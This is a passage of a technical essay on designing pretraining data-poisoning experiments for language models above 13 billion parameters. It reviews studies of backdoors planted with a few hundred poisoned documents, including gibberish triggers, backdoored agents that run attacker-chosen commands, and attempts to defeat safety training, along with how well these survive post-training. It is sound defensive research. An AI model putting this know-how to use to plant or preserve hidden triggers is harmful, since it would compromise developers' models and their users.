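# Designing data-poisoning scaling experiments beyond 13 billion parameters

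## What the experiments up to 13 billion parameters showed

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model only through its training data. The attacker puts chosen documents where the developer is likely to collect them, and the finished model behaves in a way the developer did not intend. Large language models (LLMs) are exposed to this attack because they learn from enormous amounts of public web text, which anybody can post.

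Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple hidden behaviour in models of every size they tried, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Researchers had previously measured the attacker's task as a share of the training data, which made the largest models look like the hardest targets because they train on the most text. Some models in use today have more than a hundred times as many parameters as the largest one tested, and it is not known whether a similar number of documents would be enough for them.

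### Counts and percentages

A language model is a large network of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the developer feeds the model text split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and an algorithm adjusts the parameters so that the model gets better at predicting the next token. Researchers describe the size of a pretraining run by the number of parameters, N, and the number of tokens, D. Post-training is a set of shorter stages that then turn the text predictor into an assistant.

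With a fixed computing budget, a developer can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot. A 2022 study by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues put the best balance at about 20 tokens per parameter. Researchers call a model with that ratio Chinchilla-optimal, after the model in that study. Under this rule, a model with ten times the parameters is trained on ten times as much text.

The attack in question is a backdoor, a behaviour that the model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger, such as a rare phrase. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so ordinary testing can easily miss it. To plant a backdoor, an attacker writes documents in which the trigger and the wanted behaviour occur together. Let K be the number of these documents in the training data, the poison count, and L their average length in tokens. The poison rate r is their share of all training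 tokens:

r = K × L / D

The threshold count K\* is the smallest number of poisoned examples that reliably produces a backdoor. If a backdoor takes hold only above a fixed poisoning rate, K\* must grow in proportion to D, so a model trained on twenty times the text needs twenty times as many poisoned examples. If a backdoor instead requires a fixed number of examples pairing the trigger with the behaviour, K\* stays constant and the required rate falls towards zero as D grows.

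Earlier researchers expressed the attacker's budget as a share of the training data, which is natural when the attacker's reach is estimated as a share of a source. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) assumed an attacker could poison 0.1% of the pretraining tokens, and they defended the figure with an estimate of what an attacker could reach. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues had calculated that somebody could tamper with at least 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, and Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the training data of OLMo, an open model. Multiplying the two gives a little under 0.3% of the whole dataset.

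That estimate is out of date. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) put Wikipedia at only 0.067% of the documents in a more recent corpus. The two percentages are not exactly comparable, because one is a share of documents and the other a share of text. Anthropic raises a more basic problem with percentages in its post about the 2025 study. Training data grows with the model, so a fixed percentage soon amounts to more poison than anyone would plausibly write. For a Chinchilla-optimal model of 13 billion parameters, 0.1% of the training data is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used.

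The 2024 experiments could not show whether the rate or the amount of poison matters. Zhang and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from about 600 million to 7 billion parameters, all on the same 100 billion tokens, so a given rate was also the same amount of poison at every size. In hindsight, the results at their lowest doses do contain a hint. Their simplest attack, which made the model produce gibberish, had a clear effect at rates of 0.001% (one million tokens) and above, and the next dose down was 100,000 tokens. The 250 documents in the later study contain about 420,000 tokens, which is between those two doses. The match may be luck, because the documents and tests differed.

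### Seventy-two models

Souly and colleagues trained dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained each from random weights on about 20 tokens per parameter. At 600 million and 2 billion, they also trained models on half and on double that amount of text, which varied the amount of data (D) separately from the number of parameters (N). This gave eight combinations of N and D.

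They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data for each combination at random positions, which gave 24 configurations. They trained each configuration with three random seeds, which control the chance elements of training, producing 72 models.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens. For 250 documents, the paper gives poison rates of 0.0035% at the smallest Chinchilla-optimal setting and 0.00016% at the largest. The other rates in this table are the number of poisoned tokens divided by the total number of training tokens.

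| Parameters (N) | Training tokens (D) | Tokens per parameter | Poison rate with 250 documents | One poisoned token in about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 6 billion | 10 | 0.0070% | 14,000 |
| 600 million | 12 billion | 20 | 0.0035% | 29,000 |
| 600 million | 24 billion | 40 | 0.0018% | 57,000 |
| 2 billion | 20 billion | 10 | 0.0021% | 48,000 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 20 | 0.0011% | 95,000 |
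| 2 billion | 80 billion | 40 | 0.0005% | 190,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 20 | 0.0003% | 330,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 20 | 0.00016% | 620,000 |

The planted backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish when the trigger appears and write as usual otherwise. Security researchers call this a denial-of-service attack, since it makes the model useless on any input that contains the trigger. The behaviour is fairly harmless, and the team chose it mostly because they could test for it on a raw pretrained model at any point in the training run. A backdoor that inserts flaws into computer code, for example, would be hard to measure before the model was fine-tuned to write code.

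Success here rests on perplexity, a standard gauge of how improbable a text is. For a text of T tokens it is

PPL = exp( −(1/T) × Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) )

where p is the probability that a language model gives to each token after seeing the ones before it. A perplexity of 100 means, roughly, that a typical token had a 1% chance. The team took 300 excerpts of clean text and had each model continue them, once with the trigger appended and once without. They then compared the average perplexity of the two sets of continuations. An increase above 50 counted as a successful attack, because at that point the text is noticeably degraded.

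The cut-off of 50 was chosen by eye, but this hardly affects the result because the successful runs scored several times higher. The measure's larger limitation is that it averages over prompts, so it does not give the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered prompts on which the planted behaviour appears.

### The result, and how constant "near-constant" is

The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents and worked at every size with 250 or 500. The main runs ended with perplexity increases above 200. If the 13-billion-parameter model had needed the same poisoning rate that was enough for the 600-million-parameter model, the attacker would have had to supply about 5,400 documents, but at most 250 were needed. Over this range, the number of documents needed therefore grew far less than in proportion to model size.

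The extra runs at 600 million and 2 billion parameters give the most direct evidence because they vary the amount of clean text while keeping model size fixed. Perplexity jumped after roughly the same number of poisoned documents even as the clean text grew fourfold, from half to double the optimal amount. There are no comparable runs at 7 and 13 billion parameters, where model size and the amount of clean text increase together. If extra clean text makes the attack harder and extra parameters make it easier, the two effects could be cancelling out at those sizes.

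The three tested counts are widely spaced, so the end-of-training results establish only that K\* is above 100 and at most 250. K\* could more than double from one model size to another without changing these bounds.

The training curves in Anthropic's post show the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models beginning to produce gibberish after training on about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, and the 600-million-parameter model after about 150 to 250. With 250 poisoned documents in total, the smallest model is the last to start producing gibberish, about three quarters of the way through its training. It finishes with a perplexity increase of about 240, while the larger models reach 400 or more. With 500 poisoned documents, the curves for the four model sizes are hard to tell apart.

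Any trend in this range therefore runs slightly downward, with bigger models needing a little less poison. I would not rely on it, because there are only three seeds per configuration and the difference shows up mainly in the smallest model at a dose that barely works. For the two largest models, the failed runs at 100 documents stopped almost exactly where the curves for the longer runs start to climb, so 120 or 150 documents might have worked.

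The same paper reports that the number of poisoned samples also mattered more than their share of the training data in tests that used less compute. In these tests, the team either resumed the training of Pythia, an open model, or fine-tuned models that had already been trained as assistants.

### What the study left open

Anthropic, which ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, acknowledges the main gap, which is that the pattern may not continue in larger models. The company is also unsure whether the result extends to behaviours more complex than gibberish, such as writing vulnerable code or getting round a model's safety training, which earlier work had found harder to plant. A third gap is whether the backdoors would survive post-training. The 72 models never went through it, and in the small post-training tests that Souly and colleagues ran on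 other models, the backdoor mostly disappeared.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, addressed the second and third of these together. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on poisoned text, then used clean post-training to turn each into an agent, a model that acts on a computer by issuing commands. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a command chosen by the attacker. They drew 32 answers for each test prompt and counted a success if at least one contained the command, which is a generous standard.

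With 250 poisoned documents, the success rate after post-training was 0.0% at all three model sizes. With 2,500, it was at most 1.7%. The attack worked well only at much larger doses. When poisoned data made up 0.1% of all tokens, the attack succeeded about 93% of the time on the 4-billion-parameter model with the more effective of two kinds of trigger.

This does not refute the earlier finding, because too much changed between the two studies. The behaviour was harder, it was measured later, and the low-dose runs had a single seed each. The documents were also shorter. The rates that Hu and colleagues report imply about 200 tokens per document, so their 250 documents held roughly 50,000 tokens, compared with 420,000 in the gibberish experiment. Their dose of 2,500 documents, about half a million tokens, is a fairer match, but it also barely worked. The figure of 250 therefore seems specific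 to one simple behaviour, in documents of a certain length, tested at the end of pretraining. Other backdoors may require a different fixed number of documents, or there may be no fixed number for them.

As far as the public record shows, nobody has repeated the experiment on a larger model. Searches of the preprint server arXiv on 4 December 2026 turned up no pretraining poisoning run above 13 billion parameters, though they would have missed runs published only elsewhere or kept private by a company. The largest later run they turned up used a 4-billion-parameter model, by Hu and colleagues, who write that they could not afford to test at production scale.

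Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, also trained models from scratch on poisoned data, including one with 774 million parameters, but they measured how much worse a model gets at predicting clean text as the poison rate rises. They found that the damage follows an approximate power law in the rate. The rate may well be the right variable for this kind of general damage, even if a backdoor depends on the number of poisoned documents.

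### How far away the frontier is

Developers of the most capable closed models mostly don't disclose parameter counts, so open models have to stand in for the frontier. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives the sizes of V4-Flash and V4-Pro, two models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Both are mixture-of-experts (MoE) models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, or experts. An MoE model therefore has two sizes, its total parameter count and the number of active parameters that process any one token. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) covers a newer model in the same line.

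| | The 72-model experiment | Larger or more recent models |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 13 billion at most | 284 billion (V4-Flash), 1.6 trillion (V4-Pro) |
| Active parameters | the same, since every model is dense | 13 billion (V4-Flash), 49 billion (V4-Pro) |
| Tokens per parameter | 20; also 10 and 40 at the two smallest sizes | can be far higher: nearly 300 for the 7-billion OLMo model |
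| Architecture | dense | mixture of experts, with 6 routed experts active per token in both V4 models |
| Training data | text | text and other media (V4.1-Flash) |
| Stages between poison and test | none | often a midtraining phase, then fine-tuning and reinforcement learning |

Experiments have shown the threshold staying constant only from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, a little over four doublings. The gap from there to V4-Pro depends on which parameters are counted. Measured by V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion total parameters, it is almost seven more doublings, so applying the threshold of 250 to that model means extrapolating over a longer range than the experiments covered.

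By active parameters, however, V4-Pro is less than two doublings above the largest model that Souly and colleagues trained, and V4-Flash is exactly the same size. None of the poisoning experiments described so far can show whether total or active parameters are the right measure, because all of them used dense models.

The amount of training text also differs. If a developer followed the rule of 20 tokens per parameter for a model with the dimensions of V4-Pro, the training set would contain about one trillion tokens counting only active parameters, or 32 trillion counting all parameters. The 250 poisoned documents would make up one token in 2.3 million of the smaller set and one in 76 million of the larger. The larger set would contain one poisoned document per 128 billion tokens, compared with about one per billion in the 13-billion-parameter runs. These figures only illustrate scale, and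 real training sets need not follow the rule.

Many developers go well past it, a practice known as overtraining, because a smaller model with extra training is cheaper to run than a bigger one of similar quality. The 100 billion tokens that Zhang and colleagues used were about 5% of OLMo's full dataset, so the full dataset has about two trillion tokens, or nearly 300 for each parameter of the 7-billion-parameter model. The highest ratio among the 72 models was 40 tokens per parameter, and only the two smallest sizes reached it.

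The gibberish experiment tested models immediately after pretraining, but commercial models go through more training before anyone uses them. Developers increasingly add a midtraining phase, which gives extra weight to high-quality data late in the process, and Hu and colleagues note that nobody knows how it affects poisoning. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning follow. Any of these stages could weaken the backdoor, or possibly make it easier to trigger once the model has learned to follow instructions.

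Finally, Souly and colleagues placed their documents directly into the training data, whereas on the real web, as Graf and colleagues describe, poisoned text must first appear on pages that a crawler visits and then survive the developer's filtering. Gibberish may be especially easy to filter out, since some filters remove text with high perplexity. The 250 documents in the headline result are ones the model trained on, so an attacker might have to post many more to get 250 through.

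## When to measure whether the backdoor took hold

Souly and colleagues tested their 72 models before any post-training. In some experiments, post-training removed the planted behaviour almost completely, while in others the behaviour hardly appeared until post-training began.

Post-training can also affect small and large models differently, so the apparent effect of scale depends on the stage of testing. A team that chose the stage after seeing its results could report either a steep trend with model size or no trend from the same models. To prevent this, the team has to fix its endpoint (the stage and measure that will count as the result) before training starts.

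### Why only some backdoors show up early

A pretrained model continues the text it receives, so a test at this stage needs a behaviour that an unpoisoned model would not show. Gibberish works because an unpoisoned model continues readable text with more readable text. A sudden change of language also works. In their Pythia experiments, Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German after the trigger. The language of a continuation is easy to check, and the score hardly depends on the model's general ability, which helps when comparing models of different sizes.

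A backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests cannot be measured during pretraining. A pretrained model has not been trained to refuse, so it will normally continue a harmful text with or without the trigger. Its responses to triggered and untriggered prompts differ only after safety training has taught it to refuse. Souly and colleagues gave this as their reason for instead using a backdoor that switches the model's output to German. With a harmful-compliance backdoor, they would have had to finish every pretraining run and then fine-tune the model before measuring anything.

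The agents that Hu and colleagues built fall in between. A pretrained model could in principle write the attacker's command, but the test puts each request in a chat template, the fixed markup that separates the user's words from the assistant's. The model isn't trained on that template until post-training. Before then, it scores about zero even on ordinary command-writing tasks, so a low attack score may mean either that there is no backdoor or only that the model cannot yet handle the format.

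### What post-training removed

Souly and colleagues tested on a small scale whether their language-switching backdoor would survive what they called simulated alignment. They fine-tuned a poisoned Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters on 2,000 examples of German questions answered in English. The attack success rate fell almost to 0%, with or without earlier general instruction training on 52,000 examples. They did the same with GPT-3.5-turbo, a closed OpenAI model that they had poisoned through fine-tuning, and 100 examples brought the rate below 30%, though not to zero.

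These examples directly counter the planted behaviour, so the test reasonably imitates safety training, in which developers teach a model not to give harmful answers without knowing whether anyone has planted a trigger for them. The test is a poor guide to what would happen to a gibberish backdoor or a hidden command, because a developer who doesn't suspect one has no reason to write training data against it. The near-zero result is probably close to the best a defender could achieve.

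Zhang and colleagues had used more ordinary post-training a year earlier. They began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model on examples of good answers, and followed it with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains it to favour the better of two answers. With 0.1% of the pretraining tokens poisoned, three of their four attacks still had a measurable effect afterwards:

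- The gibberish backdoor worked on up to 100% of triggered prompts.
- A backdoor that made the model repeat its own instructions leaked more text than a handwritten extraction attack on unpoisoned models, except at the smallest size.
- An attack with no trigger shifted the model's preferences between rival products and its answers to factual comparisons.

The fourth attack, a backdoor for getting round safety training, did not survive in any form that the safety classifier could detect. Together with the Pythia result, this suggests that post-training removes behaviour that its data contradicts. Safety data contains many refusals of harmful requests but nothing about gibberish after a rare phrase. Zhang and colleagues suggest instead that their models had trained on too little text to answer a harmful request coherently, and their data can't show which explanation is right.

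An older and better-known result, from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), seems to point the other way, but Evan Hubinger and colleagues installed those backdoors after pretraining, by fine-tuning on a large amount of malicious data. The backdoors resisted supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, as *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) summarises, and were more likely to persist in larger models. Because of how they were installed, we can infer little from their persistence about backdoors planted through a few hundred documents scattered through a pretraining dataset.

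### Two opposite trends with size

The two most recent studies followed poisoned models of several sizes from pretraining into post-training, and their results conflict on whether larger models retain more or less of the poisoning's effect.

In their main experiment, Hu and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1% was poison, so every size had the same poison count and the same amount of clean text. Post-training consisted of SFT, DPO and a round of reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. The two triggers tested were a rare string, which an attacker would have to place where the agent will read it, and a kind of ordinary text that can turn up in a user's own request. The figures below are for the more effective of two poisoned-document designs. They give the share of prompts on which at least one of 32 responses contained the attacker's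 command, averaged over three seeds, with the lowest and highest results in brackets.

| Trigger | Parameters | After pretraining | After SFT | After all post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 0.6 billion | 8.0% (3.0–11.7) | 14.2% (0.2–26.7) | 13.1% (0.5–30.6) |
| Ordinary text | 1.7 billion | 2.9% (1.8–4.8) | 55.9% (29.2–86.8) | 51.9% (24.4–83.5) |
| Ordinary text | 4 billion | 30.2% (1.3–85.0) | 92.0% (83.8–97.7) | 92.7% (87.9–96.7) |
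| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 0.4% (0.1–1.0) | 3.1% (0.0–6.6) | 2.1% (0.0–3.6) |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 1.1% (0.2–2.9) | 6.8% (0.4–16.0) | 4.0% (0.3–9.4) |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 0.4% (0.2–0.7) | 13.1% (5.6–22.5) | 10.5% (3.8–20.0) |

After pretraining, there is no reliable trend with model size. The largest model's 30.2% is the average of one run at 85.0% and two below 5%. After SFT, the average rises steeply with size for both triggers, and the later stages change it little. Hu and colleagues think that SFT brings out the backdoor by teaching the model the chat format, and that larger models are better at retaining a rarely seen association through post-training. The reinforcement learning used only 200 tasks, so these runs can't show the effect of a much longer stage.

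The upward trend comes from the runs at 0.1%, which contained about half a million poisoned documents each. Hu and colleagues also ran a smaller set with fixed numbers of poisoned documents, in which each model had its own roughly Chinchilla-optimal dataset of 15, 40 or 100 billion tokens. In these runs, 250 documents had no effect. With 50,000 documents and the rare string, the final success rates were 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% from the smallest model to the largest, with one seed each.

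The 20.8% is more than double the best result from the three main runs with that size and trigger, although those runs had about ten times as much poison. The main runs also had more clean text, which may have weakened the backdoor, or the 20.8% may be due to chance, since it comes from a single seed. Either way, the paper's statement that success rises with size in every configuration does not extend to these runs.

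In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend. They trained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, each on about 40 tokens per parameter. Their poison had no trigger and consisted of short questions and answers that favoured one company over a rival. To test a model, they compared the probability it gave to a sentence favouring that company with the probability it gave to the same sentence with the names swapped. The score is the share of comparisons in which the sentence favouring the company got the higher probability.

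With 0.1% poison, the pretrained models scored 19 to 21 points higher than unpoisoned models of the same size, with little difference between sizes. After SFT on clean data, the gap was 7.4 points at 65 million parameters, 0.9 at 709 million and 2.6 at 1.3 billion. About 40% of the effect remained in the smallest model and less than 15% in the two largest. At the lowest poison rate, 0.001%, the gaps after SFT ranged from 1.5 to 4.2 points with no clear trend by size, so the decline with size is well supported only at 0.1% poison.

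The amount of poison can't account for the disagreement. Graf and colleagues held the poisoning rate fixed while the dataset grew with the model, so their largest model was trained on twenty times as much poison as their smallest, yet kept less of its effect. The strength of fine-tuning is not an obvious explanation either, since each team used the same fine-tuning recipe for all its model sizes.

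The trigger may matter more. Clean fine-tuning examples seldom contain a trigger, so they do little to directly change a behaviour that depends on one, whereas almost any text about products can shift a general preference for one company. The problem with this explanation is that Zhang and colleagues also planted preferences without a trigger, and these survived both SFT and DPO in models of up to 7 billion parameters.

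The two studies also changed test formats in opposite directions. Graf and colleagues tested each pretrained model in the same format as its poison, where the effect should be strongest, and then tested the fine-tuned model in a chat template. Hu and colleagues used an unfamiliar template at the start and a familiar one at the end. These changes could lower the later scores in Graf and colleagues' study and raise them in Hu and colleagues' study, even if post-training left the poison untouched. This would help explain why one effect shrinks and the other grows, though it does not by itself explain why size matters.

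General ability could explain some of the remaining difference. An agent's backdoor counts as successful only if the model writes a complete, correct command, which larger models are usually better at. Preferring one company name to another doesn't require that skill. The poison was also less varied in the propaganda experiments. Each drew on only 40 question-and-answer pairs, which the training data must have repeated many times, while Hu and colleagues generated documents on thousands of topics. A larger model might memorise those few texts without forming a lasting preference, but nobody has tested this.

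A direct test would put both kinds of poison into the same pretraining runs, give models of every size the same post-training, and use one prompt format throughout. Until then, neither trend can safely be used to predict what happens in a frontier model. The two studies overlap only between 0.6 and 1.3 billion parameters, and the largest model in either has 4 billion.

### How the metric changes the answer

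Even at a fixed stage, the choice of success measure can change the apparent effect of size. Hu and colleagues mostly report Pass@32, the any-of-32 measure, because they argue that a deployed agent will meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. Their appendix also gives Pass@1, the share of single responses that contained the command. The two measures compare as follows for the ordinary-text trigger after all post-training.

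| Parameters | Single responses with the command (Pass@1) | Prompts with at least one in 32 (Pass@32) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.7% | 13.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 10.9% | 51.9% |
| 4 billion | 50.9% | 92.7% |

Success rises about sevenfold from the smallest model to the largest when measured by Pass@32, and about seventyfold when measured by Pass@1. Pass@32 is already close to its ceiling at 4 billion parameters. If a 70-billion-parameter model were one and a half times as vulnerable per response, at about 76%, Pass@32 could hardly rise, and a reader might conclude that the effect of scale had levelled off.

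If every response had the same independent chance p of containing the command, the two measures would be related by

Pass@32 = 1 − (1 − p)³²

A 0.1% chance per response would then give a score of about 3%, so the measure is useful for detecting rare behaviour but can also make it look more common than it is. At the middle model's rate of 10.9%, the formula gives about 97%, far above the 51.9% that Hu and colleagues found. The successes were concentrated in certain prompts and training runs, so a reader cannot work out one figure from the other and needs both.

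For backdoors that produce gibberish, an average rise in perplexity doesn't show how many responses were affected. The average rise of 200 in the 72-model experiment could mean that every continuation got moderately worse or that a quarter of them got much worse. Zhang and colleagues instead counted a response as gibberish if its perplexity under Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a separate model, was above 100. This gives a success rate, and using the same judge for every model size keeps the standard constant. It can still miss some failures, because text that repeats one word is easy to predict and so has low perplexity.

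Their safety-evading backdoor shows the risk of relying on any one score. The classifier found no increase in unsafe answers, so the attack counted as a failure. Yet the trigger often made the poisoned models produce broken text, which the unpoisoned models did not do. The poison had therefore survived post-training in some form.

A high success rate also means little if the model shows the behaviour without the trigger. In the Pythia experiments, Souly and colleagues reported how often the model stayed in English on clean prompts and on prompts with a similar but wrong trigger. Some poisoned models switched language on the wrong trigger, but none did on clean prompts. Hu and colleagues replaced the rare string with a neutral identifier and found the attacker's command in at most 0.06% of responses after post-training. Up to 1.0% of prompts produced the command in at least one of 32 responses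 (the any-of-32 measure).

The weakest positive result in the study is a useful comparison for that figure. When Hu and colleagues gave the 4-billion-parameter model 2,500 poisoned documents, or 0.0005% of its training tokens, the final success rate was 1.4% of prompts, which corresponds to roughly 22 of 32,000 responses. The same model never wrote the command on the same tasks without the trigger, so the effect is probably real, but it is hardly larger than the false-alarm rate of some of the more heavily poisoned models.

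Unpoisoned models of the same size are the other necessary control. In the propaganda study, the score of the fine-tuned models at 0.1% poison fell by 9.9 points from the smallest size to the largest, while that of the unpoisoned models fell by 5.2. Without the control, about half of the drop would have been mistaken for a loss of poison when it was an ordinary difference between small and large models. The control was simpler for the agents, because no unpoisoned model produced the attacker's command at any size or stage.

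### Endpoints for a frontier-scale test

The main endpoint should be the share of single responses that show the planted behaviour after the last stage of post-training, since this comes closest to what users would encounter. But if a test reported only this figure, a result of zero would be hard to interpret. For example, the published results for the 250-document runs by Hu and colleagues start after SFT and are 0.0% throughout, so readers cannot tell whether 250 documents failed to plant the backdoor or planted one that SFT then erased.

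Measurements at several stages would separate the two cases:

| Stage | What to measure | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| During and after pretraining | Gibberish or language switching on plain-text prompts, and the probability of the planted output with and without the trigger | Shows whether the poison had any effect before post-training |
| After SFT | Every planted behaviour, in the chat template | Shows whether learning the format reveals the backdoor or removes it |
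| After the last stage | Success per single response (the main endpoint), and success in any of a stated number of responses | Shows what remains in the finished model |
| Every stage | The same tests with no trigger and with a similar but wrong one, and on an unpoisoned model of the same size | Separates the backdoor from false alarms and ordinary errors |

The probability measure is worth the small extra effort because it can detect an effect too weak to appear in sampled responses. Using a similar measure, Graf and colleagues found a shift of 3 to 11 points in their pretrained models with only 0.001% poison. A new experiment should also report the average rise in perplexity that Souly and colleagues used, despite that measure's faults, so that its results can be compared with those for the models of up to 13 billion parameters. It should also put some small models through the same post-training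 as the large one, because the 72 existing models cannot provide the small-model results needed to measure a trend across post-trained models.

The threshold count K\* also needs a stated success rate. Souly and colleagues used 80% of triggered prompts when they fine-tuned the language-switching backdoor into GPT-3.5-turbo, and they needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to pass it. By that standard, the rare-string backdoor in the 4-billion-parameter agent has no known K\*, since only 1.8% of single responses contained the command even at 0.1% poison. A team should also report separate K\* values for the end of pretraining and for the finished model, because the first could stay near 250 as models grow while the second rises or falls.

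If an unpoisoned frontier model is too expensive to train as a control, the team can test the poisoned model with triggers that never appeared in its training data. This would show whether strange strings in general disrupt its output, but not whether the poison had changed the model's behaviour overall.

Running more test prompts takes little compute and makes each model's score more precise. With no successes in 32,000 independent responses, the true rate is probably below about 0.01%. More prompts don't reduce the variation between training runs, though. In the agent experiment, the scores of otherwise identical 4-billion-parameter models ranged from 1.3% to 85.0% at the end of pretraining. A report of a single frontier-scale run should therefore include the spread between seeds at the largest model size the team could train more than once.

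## How model size and clean data could change the count

The near-constant threshold that Souly and colleagues found could mean that neither model size nor the amount of clean text has much effect on a backdoor, or that the two have opposite effects that cancelled out. Both explanations predict the same result for every Chinchilla-optimal model, but different results for models trained with other ratios of data to parameters, as many commercial models are.

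### Two exponents and one measurement

A larger model may learn more from each example, which would lower the threshold count K\*. More clean text may dilute the poison, or overwrite what the model learned from it, which would raise K\*. A simple formula with both effects is

K\*(N, D) = A × N^(−a) × D^b

The constant A depends on the backdoor, the documents and the chosen standard of success. The exponent a describes how much a larger model helps the attacker, and b describes how much extra clean text hinders the attacker. The older assumption of a fixed poison rate corresponds to a = 0 and b = 1. If neither model size nor the amount of clean text matters, both exponents are zero. A negative b would mean that clean text helps the attacker, which has happened in some fine-tuning experiments.

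For Chinchilla-optimal models, D = 20N, and the formula becomes

K\* = A × 20^b × N^(b − a)

Only the difference b − a now affects how the threshold changes with size. Finding the same K\* at every size would show that a and b are roughly equal, but not that they are zero. Souly and colleagues come close to making this point when they write that greater model size may make poison more effective if extra clean data weakens it at least a little.

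The effects of model size and clean data no longer cancel when a model is overtrained. The general formula is K\* = A × r^b × N^(b − a), where r is the number of tokens per parameter, so when a = b the threshold depends on r alone. The table below shows the formula's predictions for three other models, assuming for illustration that K\* is exactly 250 for a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens.

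| Value of both a and b | 130 billion parameters, 20 tokens each | 13 billion parameters, 300 tokens each | 130 billion parameters, 2 tokens each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| 0.25 | 250 | 490 | 140 |
| 0.5 | 250 | 970 | 80 |
| 1 | 250 | 3,750 | 25 |

The count for a larger Chinchilla-optimal run is 250 in every row, so even an expensive run of this kind could not distinguish these cases. Training a heavily overtrained model, such as one with OLMo's ratio of nearly 300, could show which case holds.

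The extra runs at 600 million and 2 billion parameters in the 72-model experiment cover only a fourfold range of clean text, which is too narrow to reveal a small b.

### Why clean text might leave a backdoor alone

During pretraining, the worse the model predicts a document's next tokens, the more that document changes the model. If the trigger string appears only in poisoned documents, no clean document shows it followed by ordinary text, so none directly trains the model against the backdoor. By this reasoning, b should be close to zero however large D becomes. Clean text could still interfere with the backdoor indirectly, since every document adjusts the same parameters.

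Souly and colleagues tested whether clean training makes a model harder to poison later. They took checkpoints of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches and trained each on entirely poisoned batches, with the learning rate held constant. The attack reached a high success rate on all three after four batches. But each batch contained 1,024 samples, so four batches amount to about 4,100 poisoned samples. A difference of a few hundred in the number of poisoned samples needed would have been too small to detect.

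Their fine-tuning tests used much smaller doses, and the order of the data did matter. Twenty poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor at the start of fine-tuning but not at the end, after the model had trained on clean examples. Fewer poisoned examples were needed when less clean fine-tuning came first. Clean training after the poison eventually cut the backdoor's success rate to nearly zero. The team has no good explanation for the effect of earlier clean data. But the results show that clean examples can work against a backdoor when they come in one long block, even if they do little when mixed evenly with the poison.

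Another possibility is that the number of updates matters. A model updates its parameters once per batch, and Souly and colleagues suspect that it needs a certain number of successive updates on batches containing poison. In their Pythia runs, poison made up 10%, 25% or 50% of each poisoned batch, and the model needed more poisoned samples in total at higher concentrations. In ordinary pretraining, a few hundred poisoned documents scattered over many thousands of batches would nearly all land in different batches, so the number of poisoned updates would almost equal the number of poisoned documents. Adding clean batches would not change the number of poisoned updates.

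Under this explanation, batch size matters because each poisoned document contributes a smaller part of the update in a bigger batch. If a team uses bigger batches for its larger models, batch size changes along with N and D.

### Forgetting between exposures

Clean text could also matter simply because training on it takes time. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2024) studied this with harmless facts. The team resumed training OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters and inserted short passages about invented people and places. Some passages appeared once, while others appeared ten times, 100 training steps apart, either copied exactly or paraphrased. After each step, the team measured the probability the model gave to each fact's key words.

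Every exposure to a fact produced an immediate gain, which then faded. The fraction that remained fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so it dropped about as much between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000. A model learned a fact when new gains arrived before the old ones had disappeared.

The 7-billion-parameter model gained more from each exposure than the 1-billion-parameter model, as expected if a is positive. Across checkpoints trained on 170 billion to 1.5 trillion tokens, later ones did not gain more than earlier ones, so more prior training did not have the same effect as a larger model, at least for learning facts.

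From the rate of forgetting, Chang and colleagues infer a "learnability threshold", a maximum interval between exposures. If a fact comes up less often than that, the model loses each gain before the next one arrives and never learns the fact, however long training continues. If backdoors have such a limit, say τ tokens, then the attacker needs at least D/τ documents to keep the intervals short enough, and the threshold becomes

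K\* = the larger of K₀ and D/τ

where K₀ is the number needed when forgetting is not a problem. The count would stay flat up to a certain amount of clean text and then rise in direct proportion to it, as if a fixed poison rate had applied all along. Small runs would give no warning of the bend.

With 250 documents, the 13-billion-parameter runs had about a billion tokens between one poisoned document and the next. τ must therefore be around a billion tokens or more for the gibberish backdoor at that size, if such a limit exists. It may differ from the limit for facts, which Chang and colleagues expect to vary between kinds of fact. τ may also depend on batch size. When Chang and colleagues cut the batch from 2,048 sequences to 128, each exposure had a larger effect, but the model forgot so much faster that the estimated limit, measured in tokens, fell by a factor of dozens.

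### Fine-tuning with up to a hundred times more clean data

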